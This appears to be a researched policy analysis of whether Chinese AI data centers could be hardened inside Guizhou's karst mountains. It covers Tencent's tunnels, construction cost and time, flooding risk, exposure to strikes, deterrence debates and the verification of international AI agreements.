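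Separate prices for tunneling in Guizhou are hard to find. *Water Inrush Hazards in the Chaoyang Tunnel, Guizhou, China* (2020) gives a total of 75.8 billion yuan ($11.4 billion) for the 512-kilometer high-speed railway from Guiyang to Nanning, or an average of 148 million yuan per kilometer. This is only a rough guide because it includes bridges, track and stations as well as tunnels. If Tencent's five tunnels are each 200 meters long, they total about 1 kilometer and cost over five times as much per kilometer as the railway. Their width may explain some of the difference, but much of it was probably the cost of equipment.

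A 1 GW site would need about 21 tunnels of Tencent's size with 130-kilowatt racks, or 76 with Huawei's racks. The 76 tunnels would total 15 kilometers, slightly more than the 12.7-kilometer Chaoyang railway tunnel. At Tencent's pace of four months per tunnel, five crews working at once would need about 17 months to dig 21 tunnels and five years to dig 76. Twenty crews could dig the 76 in about 15 months. Guizhou probably has enough crews after decades of building mountain roads and railways, but the site would need a hill or group of hills with room for that many entrances.

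Building on the surface is faster than tunneling. A China Mobile expansion in Hohhot passed its completion inspection after 211 days, according to China Daily's *Modular builds back AI infrastructure* (2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the time to build 100 MW in China at 12 months. If a company had already bought 60 billion yuan of chips and equipment and expected them to last five years, each month of delay would waste about 1 billion yuan, more than the cost of Tencent's entire tunnel project. A commercial developer therefore has more reason to worry about how long tunneling takes than about its price.

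### Reasons to doubt that one vault proves much

Developers have built China's large AI centers on the surface, even next to Tencent's tunnels, where Huawei built its campus. The park that Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls China's largest for AI computing is also on the surface. It opened in Inner Mongolia in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW.

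These choices are weaker evidence than they look, because a company could reject tunnels that its engineers know how to build. The company pays for the tunnel and waits for it, while most of the benefit of surviving a war goes to the state. Still, as a result of these choices, nobody in China has publicly shown that they can supply hundreds of megawatts to a hall inside a mountain or run a large liquid-cooled cluster there. Project 816 shows that a plan for a big underground site can fail after most of the digging is done.

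AI training also needs more hands-on work than storage. Tencent designed its tunnels to run without day-to-day staff. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Teague and colleagues. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Technicians often have to reseat or clean optical connectors by hand. They can do this in a tunnel, unlike on the seabed, but the site would need regular shifts, fresh air, emergency exits and a steady supply of spare parts.

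### What stays outside the rock

The table shows where the main parts of a mountain data center can go and what happens if an attack destroys them.

| Part | Possible location | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and internal network | Inside | Permanent loss of computing |
| Batteries and switchgear | Inside, as at Tencent's site | Long outage |
| Transformers | Inside or outside | Outage until replaced |
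| Diesel generators | Inside, with air and exhaust shafts | No backup power |
| Chillers, dry coolers or cooling towers | Outside | Shutdown within minutes |
| Power lines and fiber | Outside, except the last stretch | Reliance on backups, or isolation |

A determined government could harden more of the site than Tencent apparently did. Transformers could go in caverns, as they often do at underground hydropower stations. A data center beside a large river could replace its chillers with a submerged water intake, which is a much smaller target. The 244 MW case would need about 6 cubic meters of water per second, a small part of the flow of a river like the Wujiang. Cables could leave the mountain on several sides.

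Generators are the hardest part to enclose at this scale. With a PUE of 1.2, the site would need about 290 MW of electricity. Diesel engines that turn 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity would burn 725 MW of fuel, and nearly all of that energy would become heat in the exhaust, the engines or the servers. The site would have to remove two and a half times as much heat as on grid power, at a time when an attack might have damaged its cooling. It would also burn roughly 1,700 cubic meters of diesel a day. A week's supply would fit in about 50 meters of one of Tencent's tunnels, but the air intakes and exhaust shafts would be large openings in the rock.

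On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Such drones could hardly reach servers deep inside a hill, but they could wreck a transformer or a row of dry coolers outside.

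Heavier weapons can threaten the halls themselves. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers struck Iran's underground nuclear sites with GBU-57 bombs, which are designed to penetrate deep into the ground before exploding. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said the bombs at Fordo had targeted its ventilation shafts. Tencent's tunnels also have wide vertical shafts, and at most 85 meters of rock above them. The bomb is usually reported to penetrate about 60 meters, and less in hard rock, so the deepest parts of the halls might survive a hit on the hilltop, but a bomb could get in more easily through a shaft. Citing a study by a U.S. Air Force think tank, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media worried about similar strikes on China's underground nuclear sites.

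### What a civil air defence grade covers

A civil air defence grade is a measure of a shelter's strength and gives little indication of whether a data center inside could keep working. In the Chinese system, a lower number means more protection. The common grades for basement shelters are 6 and 5, which correspond to nuclear blast pressures at the surface of about 0.05 megapascals (half of normal air pressure) and 0.1 megapascals (equal to normal air pressure). For conventional bombs, the basement code bases the load on a nearby explosion, not a direct hit.

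CCTV said the gates at Tencent's site met the highest level, so they should resist far more than a basement door would. But they protect only what is behind them, not a substation or a row of chillers in the valley.

The standard was also written for shelters that hold people. These shelters switch between ordinary ventilation, filtered ventilation after a gas or radiation attack, and a closed mode with no outside air. People can stay in a closed shelter for several hours before the air becomes too stale, far longer than servers could run in one. Tencent could protect its data by closing the gates, but it would have to shut down the servers.

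### Is karst "naturally solid"?

Unbroken limestone is strong, but karst limestone has cracks, channels and caves that drillers may not find until they reach them. Guizhou Daily nonetheless calls karst landforms "naturally solid" and says cave-type data centers have a design life of 100 years.

Tunneling in Guizhou's mountains can cause sudden floods, as it did in the Chaoyang railway tunnel in the south of the province. On May 30, 2018, muddy water burst from the tunnel floor while crews were drilling. They stopped excavating, drilled test holes and checked the rock every day, but on June 10 water and mud burst in again, 1,893 meters from the entrance and about 230 meters underground. Around 57,000 cubic meters poured out in 40 minutes. The water rose to 2.5 meters above the floor, high enough to cover a server rack, and swept heavy equipment out of the tunnel. Two workers and a villager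 who was cleaning near the entrance died.

*Water Inrush Hazards in the Chaoyang Tunnel* attributes the disaster to cave-riddled limestone, heavy rain and the excavation. A reservoir a kilometer away lost about 37,500 cubic meters of water within a day, so it was probably connected to the tunnel through underground channels. The flooded section was directly beneath a karst depression, which collects rain and feeds it into the ground. Guizhou has more than two such depressions per square kilometer of karst, so a campus the size of Tencent's would contain one on average. A depression can also mark an old collapse, and a new sinkhole under a substation or cooling yard could shut down a site even if its tunnels were undamaged.

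A tunnel can still flood after it is finished. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied the Dongshan highway tunnel, where water broke in several times during construction and after opening. *Genesis analysis of karst groundwater inrush and prediction of its water inflow*, a study of the Huxitai Tunnel, explains that dense networks of cracks and channels carry rainwater into karst tunnels very quickly, so extreme rain can cause sudden, massive floods. A road tunnel can close for a day while it drains, but a flood in a server hall could destroy billions of yuan of equipment. If the hall relied on electric pumps, a power cut could also flood it. Builders can avoid this by sloping the floors so that water drains without pumps.

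All this evidence comes from tunnels that had problems, because engineers seldom write papers about dry ones. Guizhou has built many tunnels through karst, and trains have run through Chaoyang since 2023. Data center builders also have more choice of site than railway builders, who have to follow a route. They can pick a hill that stands well above the water table, survey it with radar and test drilling, and give up on a bad site early. Tencent seems to have done something like this, since its tunnels are short and have entrances partway up a slope.

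A hall high in a small hill drains easily but has little rock above it to protect it. Building deeper adds protection but brings the hall closer to groundwater under pressure. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment and Mechanism of Water Inrush in Water-rich Deep-buried Karst Tunnel*, call sudden flooding the main geological disaster in deep, wet karst tunnels. A site deep enough to survive the largest penetrating bombs would therefore face more of this risk than Tencent's did.

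The 100-year figure matches the design life that Chinese codes set for the main structure of major road and railway tunnels. It is plausible for a tunnel lining, but it isn't evidence that Guizhou's rock is unusually safe, and the servers will need replacing about every five years.

### What analysts say about hardened Chinese data centers

In 2025, writers on AI deterrence became interested in attacks on data centers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. The three expect cyberattacks and possibly physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. An attacker could stop the work inside a mountain site by cutting off its power, without breaking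 through the rock.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models such strikes and finds that they would delay a country's AI development by roughly one to five years. It warns that an attack would push the targeted country to spread its leading AI projects among hardened facilities under military or intelligence control. The model varies the share of a country's computing that an attacker destroys, up to 90 percent, but not how well each site is protected. A cluster of 116,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 6 percent of China's official AI computing in March 2026. One mountain with the floor space of Tencent's could therefore hold a meaningful part of the computing that survived such an attack, but far too little to make the attack pointless.

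American policy writers have also begun to discuss the option. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends an exercise on how the United States might intervene to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Wilkins (2026) covered the proposal under a more dramatic headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. An exercise would test whether strikes could work. Hardened sites would complicate such strikes, but the report's summary does not discuss those sites.

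Guizhou's location already gives its data centers some protection. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, argues that data centers inside large countries like China are safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. This applies equally to Huawei's surface campus and the neighboring tunnels, which weakens the case for paying to build underground.

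The most specific claim about hidden Chinese AI computing concerns Beijing. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a military complex under construction southwest of the capital could contain an underground AI center. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, points to the site's size of about 1,500 acres (600 hectares), signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake that could provide cooling and partly hide the heat. Webster acknowledges there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

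The lake would probably hide less than Webster hopes. Teague and colleagues calculated that 150 MW of heat released into calm fresh water could warm it by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer when only the top layer mixes. They consider a rise above 0.3°C potentially detectable. Their calculation assumes a particular layout and a weak current, but they conclude that lakes are a bad place to hide a large data center.

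Teague and colleagues, who study treaty verification, think a country trying to evade an AI agreement would be more likely to build underground than underwater. It could use a mine or an excavated cavity with its own power supply, and disguise the construction as mining or civil works. Guizhou would suit that disguise. The Chaoyang tunnel alone must have produced nearly 2 million cubic meters of rock if its cross-section was about 150 square meters, twice as much as the 21 tunnels in the 1 GW example. But Teague and colleagues think an ordinary-looking industrial building would be even easier to hide, because trucks and workers attract no attention there. A government that wanted secrecy more than protection might therefore choose such a building instead of a tunnel.

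*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, particularly those covering AI in data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some detection methods would work poorly on well-hidden sites. It suggests checking building designs for secret rooms, using satellite and infrared images, and collecting records from equipment suppliers. Supplier records may be the most useful for a tunnel, because putting equipment underground doesn't hide its purchase. Filling Tencent's halls to 244 MW would take about 160,000 chips like those at Horinger, more than a third of the number of AI chips Guizhou reported in August 2026.

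Military sites would be harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might see other secrets. Disputes over inspections can end in a narrower agreement. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections to verify, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

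None of these arguments appears to use Guizhou as evidence. Webster's is about Beijing, and Teague and colleagues discuss underground sites without naming a Chinese example. This is a little surprising, since Tencent's tunnels are the best-documented case of a Chinese company putting servers inside a mountain. Analysts may not know about them, or may consider a company's backup site irrelevant to a military AI program.

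### What public sources leave out

A search of public sources would probably miss a military site, because such a site would normally have neither the publicity Tencent sought nor public filings like those for Huawei's substations. The government kept Project 816 secret until 2002, 18 years after canceling it.

Even ordinary data centers in China are poorly counted. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 GW of capacity, and found that published estimates of the national total differed by a factor of 15. A 244 MW tunnel site would be about 1 percent of the capacity they mapped. Gui'an's electricity figures are evidence against a hidden site the size of Colossus 2 there, but not against a much smaller one or one elsewhere in the province. No AI cluster has been documented inside a Guizhou mountain, and Tencent's storage tunnels are not evidence of one, but given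 these gaps in the data, the lack of documentation is only weak evidence that none exists.
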